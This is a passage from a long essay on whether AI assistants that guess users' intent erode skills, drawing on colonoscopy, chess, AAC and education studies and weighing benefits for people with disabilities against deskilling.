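The pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their thinking skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they stop paying attention. The study had 16 pilots and no random assignment, so they couldn't rule out that some people are both more distractible and worse at navigating. If following the automation does preserve skills, a visible repair has an advantage because it gives the tenant something to follow.

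### What happened to colonoscopy doctors

The best-known evidence on AI and skill decay comes from four clinics in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, which they used on some days but not others.

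The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall, because other things changed in the same months. The patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, although the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors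 spent looking.

The fall was also largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates. A clinic that has an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three even if nothing changes (regression to the mean). Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

The result is harder to interpret because the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, a lower rate than before they had any AI. In an earlier trial, this system raised detection by about a fifth, so doctors who kept their skill and saw similar patients should have reached about 34%. Either the doctors had become less effective even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

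If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than ability. They were still doing nearly half of their examinations without it, and three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognize an adenoma. The researchers' explanation is that people who get used to such a system become less motivated and focused when it is off. Doctors could regain motivation and focus much faster than they could relearn a skill.

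### Whether the skill comes back

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a trial in Norway, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then entirely without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

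| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate looks higher afterwards than before, but some doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase, and the gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. Neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI.

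The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. So a small loss is possible, but one as large as the 31% fall in odds in Poland is unlikely. But the two studies counted different things. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed in Poland, so any loss there may have involved small growths, and the Norwegian study did not count the smallest ones.

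Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was real but would disappear once doctors stopped using AI. Neither study measured recovery. The Polish study didn't cover a period after AI use ended. The Norwegian study didn't test doctors without AI during the months when they were using it, so nobody knows whether the Norwegian doctors ever got worse. To measure recovery, researchers would have to test the same people without AI before the months of AI use, during them, and at several points afterward.

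Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026). After a clinic introduced AI, detection without it held steady, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Ordinary experience over the three years could have offset a loss. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the wider medical literature up to August and concluded that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any such harm is.

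### Losses that people don't notice

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that people who use AI may not notice their skills fading because they are still doing the job, unlike someone who has stopped playing the piano. A surgeon whose AI assistant suggests each step still performs successful operations and may take them as proof of their own skill. The researchers also expect AI to cause more decay than an autopilot does, because it takes over more of the thinking, and thinking skills fade faster. They present these claims as theory and collected no data.

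A 2018 study of office work by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues fits the theory. Accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and once it was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The system didn't use AI, but bookkeeping is closer to the paralegal's work than flying is.

Beginners may be even less able to notice a gap in their skills, because they have no earlier standard to compare themselves with. In a 2026 perspective article in *Nature Medicine*, Ke and colleagues propose three ways medical students could fail to develop clinical reasoning. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) summarizes them. AI may supply answers before students learn to reason their way to them. Students may not learn when to trust an answer and when to check it. They may also stop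 monitoring their own thinking and no longer recognize when they are unsure.

This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence from training is thin. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better later results for doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six. A meta-analysis of five trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that AI helped trainees while they used it, and named their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

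Ke and colleagues recommend that students show they can reason without AI before they use it as a clinical tool. This is harder to arrange outside medical school, because everyday tasks such as writing letters don't require certification.

### The case for letting some skills go

If the paralegal gets worse at drafting letters on their own but always has an AI assistant that writes good ones, it's not obvious that this harms anyone. People gave up slide rules and tables of logarithms without much regret.

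Calculators are the usual precedent. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that average students who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at pencil-and-paper mathematics. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When students took tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use had not hindered their skills.

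These students were still having mathematics lessons. The results show that people can use a tool and keep the skill when somebody teaches it, but the tenant has no such teacher. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine. It argues that fears about calculators proved unfounded because schools adapted to protect core skills, and that the comparison with AI is imperfect because AI is moving into judgement and interpretation.

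There are signs that satellite navigation weakens drivers' spatial memory. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Thirteen returned three years later, and those who had used GPS most in between had declined the most. The follow-up group was small, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to use GPS. Even if the loss is real, many drivers would accept it because they get lost less often than they used to.

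In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while his friend Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

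This challenges the unassisted test. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, taking it away for a test impairs him, so the result is a poor measure of what he can do in ordinary life. By the same reasoning, researchers should test the tenant with the assistant, since that is how the tenant will write letters.

However, Otto's notebook has features that the assistant may lack. He always carries it, trusts what is written in it, and wrote the address there himself after accepting it as true. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether that last feature is essential, but the argument is weaker for silent repair than for a notebook because silent repair lacks it. If the assistant writes that the heating failed on Wednesday, the tenant never believed that beforehand and may not believe it after sending the letter.

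### When a lost skill still matters

Tools sometimes fail or aren't available. How much a lost skill matters then depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Autopilots rarely fail, but a pilot who can't take over may crash, so airlines pay for regular practice. A tenant whose assistant is down can usually wait until tomorrow to write a letter. On this argument alone, most people could let their letter-writing skills fade, though not someone whose job includes urgent letters that nobody else can write.

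A second reason to keep a skill is to check the tool's work. But Bainbridge pointed out that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. In one trial that Sánchez reviewed, doctors trained in how AI works were still misled by its mistakes. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, a skill they would need to supervise it.

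People can benefit from a tool without catching every error. Macnamara and colleagues cite earlier reviews of automation, which found that busy people do better on average by relying on a system only when it is more than about 70% accurate. Macnamara and colleagues also accept that people may not need to keep up a skill where AI becomes nearly perfect at it. But they worry about fields such as medicine, where new problems keep appearing. For example, a new virus may cause symptoms that no system has learned to recognize.

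Later skills can also depend on basic ones. A child who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 has more attention left for algebra than one who has to work it out. This could explain why calculators seemed to do harm in fourth grade and not later, although the meta-analysis didn't test that explanation. It is unknown how much basic skills matter for adults whose assistant can do the advanced work too.

### Whether request-writing is worth keeping

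Calculators and satellite navigation are less reassuring about request-writing than about task skill, because they require complete requests.

| Tool | What the user must specify | What the tool takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The exact calculation | The arithmetic |
| Satellite navigation | The destination | The route |
| Assistant with intent inference | A topic, such as "email landlord heating" | The purpose, the content and the wording |

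A shopper using a calculator to find the price after a 15% discount still has to work out that they should multiply by 0.85. If they enter the wrong calculation, the calculator won't correct it. Students who used calculators were therefore still practising how to turn a problem into a precise request, and the evidence that they lost little skill doesn't cover a tool that does this step for them.

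The case for giving up the skill is that the third row may be enough. If assistants always understood, a tenant would gain nothing from spelling out what the assistant already knew. Some of what people learn about prompting is also specific to one product, like the wording that older voice assistants could handle, and nobody needs to preserve it once the product improves.

But an assistant can't always understand what a user wants, however capable it becomes, because some of what it needs to know is only in the user's head. It may find the two ignored phone calls in the tenant's phone records, but it can't find out whether the tenant would prefer a quick repair or money off the rent if the tenant hasn't decided. Making that decision is part of the skill of writing requests, and better guessing by the assistant doesn't replace it.

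People also make requests of other people. The tenant has to tell a plumber which radiator is cold and when someone will be home, describe a pain to a doctor, and leave instructions for a babysitter. These listeners know less than an assistant with access to the tenant's messages, and some can't ask questions later. A babysitter who doesn't know about an allergy may not think to ask about one.

Assistants could take over some of these exchanges too. The plumber's booking system could ask which radiator is cold, and the tenant's assistant could answer. The tenant would then need the skill less often, mostly in conversations that are urgent, private or face to face. A person who calls an ambulance may have to say where they are and what has happened without help.

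Dealing with other people also provides practice. Most tenants explain things to somebody every day, whereas none of the 16 pilots had recently navigated without a computer. Tenants' skill at making requests may therefore fade less than the pilots' navigation did, or fade only in writing. But friends and colleagues also fill in missing details, so the best practice probably comes from strangers, who don't know which flat the tenant lives in or that the landlord has already ignored two calls.

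## People for whom intent inference provides access

Most tenants could type a fuller request than "email landlord heating" in less than a minute. But suppose a tenant has ALS, a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles, and types by looking at letters on a screen. This tenant knows what the landlord needs to hear: "Email my landlord that the heating failed on Tuesday, I have called twice and had no answer, and I want it repaired by Friday." At the speed researchers measured for one eye-gaze typist, those 24 words would take almost six minutes to type, while "email landlord heating" would take 44 seconds.

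This tenant has already worked out what to ask for, which is the part worth practising. They would spend the extra five minutes moving their eyes from key to key. If the assistant can find the two calls in the phone records and guess the rest, it saves them a lot of effort. The case against silent repair is that people lose practice when an assistant fills in what they leave out, but this tenant would lose very little.

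### Typing with the eyes

People who can't rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which ranges from picture boards to devices that read typed text aloud. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech can exceed 150 words a minute, while typing on an AAC device can be as slow as two words a minute.

*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) tested SpeakFaster, a system that reduces how much users have to type. The user enters only the first letter of each word, so "I saw him play in the bedroom" becomes "ishpitb". A language model uses these letters and the conversation so far to suggest up to five sentences. If one is right, the user selects it and the device speaks it. If none is right, the user can spell out a word to narrow the guesses or replace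 a single wrong word in a nearly correct sentence.

Two men with ALS tried it. Neither could speak or move his limbs, and both typed with their eyes every day. The table shows their speeds in words per minute.

| | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man, sentences from a script | 4.05 | 6.54 | +61% |
| First man, his own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 | +46% |
| Second man, his own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 | +29% |

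The gain in the middle row could be due to chance. The comparison for the second man is also rough, because his usual speed comes from six months of everyday conversation and his SpeakFaster speed from 27 phrases in test conversations. But a gain of this size matters a great deal to someone who speaks at four words a minute.

The same system barely helped 19 people without disabilities who typed on a phone. They were 13% faster on average with scripted sentences and 10% slower with their own. Reading the suggestions and operating the system took them about 1.7 seconds per word and saved them 1.4 seconds of typing. The first man spent 5.2 seconds per word on the same extra steps, but keystrokes alone took him 14.8 seconds per word on his usual keyboard, so he had far more time to save. Developers who tested such a feature only on typical users would probably drop it.

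SpeakFaster infers less than an assistant that writes a whole letter from three words. Users have to compose the full sentence in their heads before they can type the first letter of each word, and they choose from the suggestions before anyone hears the sentence. They communicate faster and still make every decision about what to say.

Choosing takes time, however. The first man took about 13 seconds to pick a suggestion for a scripted sentence and 21 seconds for one of his own, several times as long as a keystroke. When the system is almost certain to be right, he would save time if it applied its guess without asking. This is a strong argument for silent repair, especially for typing errors. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a system for people who type by blinking, in which a language model corrects typos, spacing and capital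 letters. Pointing out a mistimed blink would teach the person nothing, because the error doesn't come from a gap in knowledge.

### Spelling, reading and a second language

People with dyslexia often know what they want to say but have trouble spelling it or reading it back. In *LaMPost* (Goodman and Morris, 2022), 19 adults with dyslexia tried an email program that could outline their ideas, suggest changes, write a subject line and rewrite a passage. The rewriting and subject-line features were popular, but the researchers concluded that language models at the time might not be accurate enough for these users. Models have improved a lot since then, so accuracy is probably less of an obstacle now.

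Visible repair suits people with dyslexia less well than it suits most people, because a note listing the assistant's assumptions is more text to read, and reading is part of their difficulty. Many adults without dyslexia also find reading difficult. In the OECD Survey of Adult Skills published in December 2024, an average of 26% of adults across the participating OECD countries scored at Level 1 or below in literacy. At best, they could understand short texts and lists in which the information was clearly marked. The survey does not test writing, but someone at this level is unlikely to find it easy to write a formal complaint.

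Second-language English speakers may be able to write an excellent complaint in another language. ChatGPT helped the second-language students in the essay experiment described earlier improve their essays, but students who are there to learn English need to practise the wording themselves. A tenant who moved to the country last month and needs to complain about a cold flat may also want to learn English, but not necessarily by writing this letter.

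Aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, makes the problem harder. It can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing, and its severity varies widely. Someone who can't find the word "radiator" could do well with an assistant that guesses it. Someone who can't explain what happened may need help with the content itself, which makes a wrong guess both more likely and harder to catch. A clarifying question can be a poor substitute for a guess, because the person has to understand it and then find the words to answer.

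For people whose speech is slurred or otherwise atypical, intent inference begins before the assistant starts on the task, because dictation software has to guess each word they say. If it made them repeat every uncertain word, dictation would be useless to some of them.

### Asking about a photograph

A blind person who wants to know whether a food suits their diet can photograph the label and ask an AI system, but may not know what the photograph shows. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 blind people used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. The participants practised in a laboratory and then used the app in daily life for ten days, producing 418 conversations.

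At the time, the app described the whole scene in the first photograph before users could ask a question about it. Six of the 11 considered this a critical limitation because they had to listen to a long description before getting to what they needed. In daily life, people typed or dictated a median of 10 words per conversation and heard a median of 160.

In the laboratory, the researchers taught participants several ways to steer the app, including stating their goal. One woman first asked how many grams of protein a soup mix contained. With some guidance, she changed this to "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" The second version lets the app select the relevant facts.

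Nine of the 11 tried this technique in the laboratory, and eight of them said they would use it again. Two participants were reluctant at first because they trusted their own questions more than the app's ability to infer what they wanted. One, who was cutting down on salt, said she would just ask how much sodium the food contained. Both used the technique repeatedly at home and later named it a favourite. The other found that the app saved him time by applying his stated goal to later photographs.

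Most of the time, though, participants asked plain questions. On average, about three-quarters of each person's conversations at home included at least one. One participant who was choosing shoes for a concert asked whether it was wet outside and didn't mention the high heels. She had turned her goal into a factual question herself, and didn't get any advice the app might have given about shoes.

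Sometimes people couldn't have given more detail even if they wanted to. The researchers suggested describing a lost object, such as keys with a round green keychain. Ten of the 11 participants liked the idea, but they used it in fewer than 7% of their conversations at home. One woman didn't know what her own keychain looked like. An assistant that required a description before searching would have needed information she couldn't get.

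### When the guess is wrong

An assistant's mistakes are easier for some of these groups to catch than for others.

| Who is asking | What makes a full request costly | How they could catch a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| An eye-gaze typist | Each keystroke | By reading the result, which takes some time |
| Someone with dyslexia or low literacy | Spelling and reading | By having the result read aloud |
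| A second-language speaker | Vocabulary and tone | By translating it, though the tone may be hard to judge |
| A blind person with a photograph | Not knowing what it shows | By touch, prior knowledge, or asking someone else |

The people who benefit most from an AI's guesses can also be the least protected from wrong ones. One participant rejected Be My AI's answer that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 because she knew it couldn't be that old. Others accepted wrong answers about the layout of a microwave or washing machine because they had no easy way to check.

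AAC users have been raising their own objections for years. In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried a language model that extended short replies, answered questions about their lives and turned a word or two into a request for help. They expected it to save time and effort but wanted the phrases to sound like them. Borgula (2023) reports in *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities* that some phrases were too formal and showed less of the person's personality. Valencia explained that AAC users take pride in choosing their words because that is how they show others who they are.

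Training a model on the person's own words is an obvious remedy. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this with its lead author, Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC for more than a decade. Weinberg saved nearly 20,000 of his messages over seven months, trained a model on most of them, and used its suggestions for three months. He typed on a phone keyboard and usually showed people the screen.

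He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages. The app offered one after almost every word, so he was bound to ignore most of them, and the suggestions didn't take into account what anyone had said earlier in the conversation. When he did accept one, he usually accepted all of it, and some suited him very well. For example, when he started to explain knishes to a colleague, the model supplied "a Jewish food that's basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes".

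Other situations went badly. While he helped a friend fix some code, he rejected 738 suggestions and used two. At an airport, late for a flight, he rejected all 130. Over time, he noticed that the model's suggestions steered conversations towards familiar topics and phrases. At least once, he accepted an ending to a sentence that was accurate but wasn't what he had originally intended to write.

This last example is hard to classify as either help or interference. *The AI That Tells a Joke With You*, from the University of Maryland College of Information, describes another study in which a participant said that the AI "matched my intentions and also influenced it". In *Why So Serious?* (2024), Weinberg and colleagues tested AI help with well-timed jokes. They report that some AAC users accepted less control over their words in return for speed, while others worried about authenticity.

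Other people also often assume that AAC users are not the source of their own words, and AI gives them another reason to doubt, as Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) point out in *Let's Look Before We Leap*. After Weinberg began using the new app, a friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." A tenant who can type at normal speed would rarely face this suspicion over a polite letter.

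Frisch and colleagues note that corrections can take up most of an AAC user's time, and they suggest that a system should rely less on its predictions when it detects that the user is making many corrections. One of the blind participants objected that the app had left things out of a description because it classed them as inappropriate. He began asking for details step by step to get around the filtering, but he first had to suspect that something was missing.

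### Whether the aids cost people skill

Special education has a similar debate, between remediation and compensation. Remediation tries to train a weak skill until it is strong enough. Compensation works around the weakness with a tool or another method, so that the student can do the work that depends on that skill. A student with dyslexia could spend an hour on spelling exercises or write a history essay with a spelling checker.

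*Integrating AI-Enhanced AAC into the IEP*, an article for people who plan support for students with disabilities, argues for the second approach because such tools provide equity, not an unfair advantage. It gives the example of Maria, a ninth-grader who uses an eye-gaze device and can manage sentences of two or three words. With AI suggestions, she could build longer ones from a few selections. If her teacher wants to know what she thinks about a novel, an assignment without the suggestions would mostly measure how fast she can type.

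In a 1996 study by Charles MacArthur and colleagues, middle-school students with learning disabilities corrected 9% of their spelling errors without help and 37% with a spelling checker. In 1998, MacArthur reported on five children aged nine and ten with severe writing problems, who wrote journals using word prediction and software that read their text aloud. Four of the five had spelled between 42% and 75% of their words correctly before using the software, and all four reached at least 90% with it.

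The children made these large gains while writing with the software. The results show that the aids compensated for the children's difficulties, but not whether the children later spelled better or worse without them. Nearly two-thirds of the errors in the first study remained, which shows how much a checker can miss. Without an aid, people who could never find every error alone may be left with a text full of mistakes, however much they practise.

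Schools can combine both approaches, as with arithmetic lessons and calculators. A child could have spelling lessons in the morning and use a spell checker for history in the afternoon. The harder decision is how long to continue the lessons if they aren't working, because they take time the child could spend on history.

Zisk and Niemeijer, who work for a company that makes AAC apps, worry most about people who are still learning to read and write. Many AAC users never get consistent literacy teaching. A language model can produce sentences for them, but checking those sentences requires reading and editing skills they haven't had the chance to learn. Zisk and Niemeijer expect the technology to mainly benefit people who are fully literate but find typing physically hard. They also argue that expert AAC users should make these trade-offs for themselves.

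The evidence cited for the warning about lost skills is the Polish colonoscopy study and the brain-activity study of essay writers. Both have serious weaknesses, and neither involved AAC. Cai et al. and Weinberg et al. measured speed and use, but not how well people could compose messages after using the system for a long time. The worry about beginners is reasonable because they have the most left to learn, but it is still a prediction.

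Experienced AAC users may also be better than anyone else at planning what to say. In *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine adults whose devices speak exactly what they type. Before a meeting, they consider who will be there and what might come up, write messages in advance, and listen to how each one sounds. Some store an explanation of how they communicate for people who have never met an AAC user. John, whose remark gave the study its title, called this way of communicating "an acquired skill and mindset".

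This takes great skill at writing requests, which these people developed because their devices don't fill in anything for them. An assistant that guessed well would give them less reason to keep practising. But they didn't choose this training, and not all of them are comfortable with it. Another participant said he struggled to prepare because he couldn't know what other people would say. It would be odd to keep a device slow just to preserve its users' skill at coping with it.

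The blind participants offer a little evidence for the other side. Be My AI didn't guess their goals, and within ten days the two doubters had learned to state them. Another participant noticed during the final interview that she got more specific answers when she was clearer about what she wanted. But the researchers had taught them the techniques and asked them to experiment, so they may have learned very little from the app's failure to guess alone.

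### Who pays for added friction

Suppose a developer tries to protect users' skills by making the assistant ask a question before every task. It asks the tenant, "Has the heating failed, or is the bill too high?" and the tenant replies, "It has failed since Tuesday." The table shows typing times for that five-word answer and for the 24-word request from the start of this section.

| Typist | Seconds per word | Five-word answer | 24-word request |
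|---|---|---|---|
| AAC user at two words a minute | 30 | 2 min 30 s | 12 min |
| First man in the SpeakFaster study | 14.8 | 1 min 14 s | 5 min 55 s |
| Second man in the SpeakFaster study | 7.4 | 37 s | 2 min 58 s |
| Phone typists in the same study | 2.3 | 11 s | 54 s |

These times are for typing on ordinary keyboards and exclude reading the question and deciding what to say. At 20 tasks a day, typing the answers would take a phone typist less than four minutes and the first man nearly 25.

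The formula for when to ask a question can take this into account. In the earlier example, answering cost the tenant 0.1, and the question was worth asking if the assistant's best guess had less than a 0.875 chance of being right. The first man takes about 6.6 times as long per word as the phone typists. If his cost rises in proportion, it is 0.66, and the question is worth asking only if

0.8 × (1 − p) > 0.66, which means p < 0.175,

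where *p* is the chance that the guess is right. With these numbers, the assistant should almost never ask him anything.

That goes too far, because it assumes that a wrong guess does the same harm to both typists. If the first man has to correct the letter, he pays for those words at 14.8 seconds each as well. Suppose a correction takes eight words and the guess is right 70% of the time. Guessing then costs an average of

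0.3 × 8 = 2.4 words,

compared with five for the question. For the first man, that is 35 seconds instead of 74. For a phone typist, it is 5 seconds instead of 11. If typing is the only cost and both of them notice every error, guessing is better for both whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time. The slow typist doesn't need a different rule in this case, but loses 6.6 times as much time whenever the assistant follows the wrong one.

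The form of the questions matters as well as their number. The first man needed between 3.5 and 5 seconds for one keystroke, so if he could answer by pressing 1 or 2, typing his answer would take a few seconds instead of more than a minute. A blind user would still have to listen to the choices, and someone with aphasia would still have to understand them. The same amount of friction is unlikely to suit all of them, which is a reason to make the amount of help adjustable.

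Developers could easily overlook these costs. Beneteau and colleagues cite estimates that between 0.5% and 1.5% of people use AAC, and not all of them type with their eyes. Suppose that one user in 100 types like the first man and the rest type like the people with phones. The average time to answer the question is then

0.99 × 11.3 + 0.01 × 73.9 = 11.9 seconds,

which is only 0.6 seconds more than if nobody typed with their eyes. A developer who looked at that average would conclude that the question costs people about 12 seconds, although one person in every hundred spends more than a minute on it.

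## Designs that help without doing all the work

Clarifying questions are only one way for an assistant to leave users some of the work. The table shows six ways to handle a tenant's request, "email landlord heating", starting with the one that leaves the tenant the least to do.

| Design | What the tenant gets | Work that returns to the tenant | Trials with AI that tested later ability |
|---|---|---|---|
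| Silent repair | A finished letter | None | None that isolate the silence |
| Visible repair | The letter and a note of what the assistant assumed | Checking the assumptions | None found |
| Clarifying question | "Has the heating failed, or is the bill too high?" | Supplying a missing fact | None found |
| Hints before answers | A reminder that landlords need to know when a fault began | Choosing the details and writing the letter | A few, mostly in mathematics |
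| Attempt first | Comments on the tenant's own draft | Writing the letter and looking for gaps in it | A few, with mixed results |
| Help that fades | A full letter at first, then an outline, later only comments | Eventually, everything | None found |

Only the last two designs make the tenant notice for themselves what is missing.

A good argument for fading, or gradually reducing help, is that people learn more from worked examples as beginners and more from practice once they have experience. But setting the right pace requires knowing how well the tenant writes alone, and most of the letters available to the assistant are ones it helped write.

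### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani compared two of these levels of help in a 12-week chess course. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, they recruited 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half aged 18 or younger. Participants earned $10 and could win bonuses of up to $150, so they had a reason to improve.

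All the players faced a chess program that alerted them when a position had a best move worth looking for, but didn't reveal the move. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found it or showed and explained the move they had missed. The researchers randomly gave half the players one extra feature. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, their page about the platform, describes it as a button that revealed the best move on demand.

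Players with the button did better in training games. But when they later played without help, they had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for players with only the alerts, Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The gap remained weeks after the course ended.

The button gave more help than the alerts did, because it supplied the answer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the amount of help from the effect of who controlled its timing, though people often describe it as a study of who should control the timing. A button that gave only a hint might have done less harm.

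Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this alone would have cut their gain to

0.76 × 64% = 49%.

Their actual gain was 30%, so playing less probably explains only part of the loss. The researchers traced the rest to players asking for help with moves they could have found with some effort. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

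The players knew that relying on AI help was hurting their learning. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* quotes one as saying, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Yet requests for AI help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Learning suffered less among players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the course, but stronger players fared no better than weaker ones.

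Having the button could not hurt a person with perfect self-control, because they could ignore it. These players apparently knew they lacked that self-control. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of those with the button picked "no tips", the most popular answer.

The alerts worked well even though they took over part of the player's task. Nobody tells a player in a real game that a position deserves extra thought, so the alerts could have left players unable to spot such positions. Both groups improved more than club members outside the study, which is mildly reassuring, although people who sign up for a course may improve faster anyway.

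### Telling people how they use the assistant

Another approach is to keep answers available but show people what they are delegating to the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 UK adults, who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. During practice, the assistant explained how to approach each problem but gave the complete answer only if the participant asked.

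Some participants received metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback about their own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It didn't tell them to ask for less help. Others earned points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for nothing or only for guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer.

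| | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Across the combined groups, people who received feedback scored about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for those who had AI without feedback. About the same share of people with and without feedback asked for at least one complete answer, but feedback made them less likely to do it twice in a row. After asking for one answer, people with feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

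The points had no clear effect on requests for complete answers or on test scores. People with points used the assistant less overall, but when they used it, they still mostly asked for complete answers.

The result for feedback is promising but uncertain. The researchers preregistered their predictions and used one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the odds of a correct test answer runs from 2% lower to 133% higher, so it just includes no effect. The test also came straight after practice. Feedback may have prevented a loss from using the assistant, but people who received it did only about as well as people who had practised without AI.

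Access to the assistant without feedback or points did not clearly lower scores either. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because people had to ask explicitly for an answer. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did, whereas most people in the earlier fraction experiment with GPT-5 said they had used the assistant mainly for answers. An assistant that explains first by default may therefore be enough to prevent some of the harm, as the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school did. But the estimate for the AI-only group is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in the fraction experiment.

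Maier and colleagues propose adding such feedback to general-purpose assistants because it doesn't require withholding anything. In their example, the assistant tells a student which step it has been doing for them in a type of integration problem. In the tenant's case, the assistant could add a line under the fifth letter pointing out that it had chosen the purpose and the deadline every time. Nobody has tested whether such a message would lead the tenant to make those choices.

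### Comments on the user's own work

An assistant can also let the user try first and then comment. Whether users act on the comments depends heavily on what the assistant comments on and how.

*Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a semester-long trial with 329 students in a design and programming course. The students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and received one of three kinds of AI feedback on their drafts, assigned at random. Directive feedback specified what to change and often how. Metacognitive feedback only prompted students to think, for instance about whether a question made sense without its answer options. The third kind combined both.

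| Suggestions | Students revised the draft | Quality of the result (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 21.1% | 3.62 |
| Metacognitive | 12.1% | 3.72 |
| Both | 27.5% | 3.75 |

Students acted least often on questions that left all the thinking to them. The difference in how often they acted on directive and combined suggestions could be due to chance, as could the differences in quality. The combined suggestions were also much longer, averaging 134 words compared with 83 for the directive ones.

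A tenant asked "Is there anything else your landlord should know?" may decide there isn't. "Add the date the heating failed" is more likely to work, but then the assistant has found the gap for the tenant. The trial can't show which kind of prompt teaches more, because the researchers measured revisions and the quality of the work but never tested students without feedback. Fan counts it among the trials showing that the form of help changes unaided ability, but these measurements don't support that conclusion.

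How an assistant presents its feedback also matters. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI feedback on study materials. When help was optional, students opened it for only 1% of drafts. When the feedback appeared automatically, in 79% of cases they moved on to assessing their own work without editing it. Students made the most revisions when they could select suggestions.

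The chess players overused optional help, but these students ignored it. One likely reason is that the chess button completed the task, while asking for comments on a draft usually creates more work.

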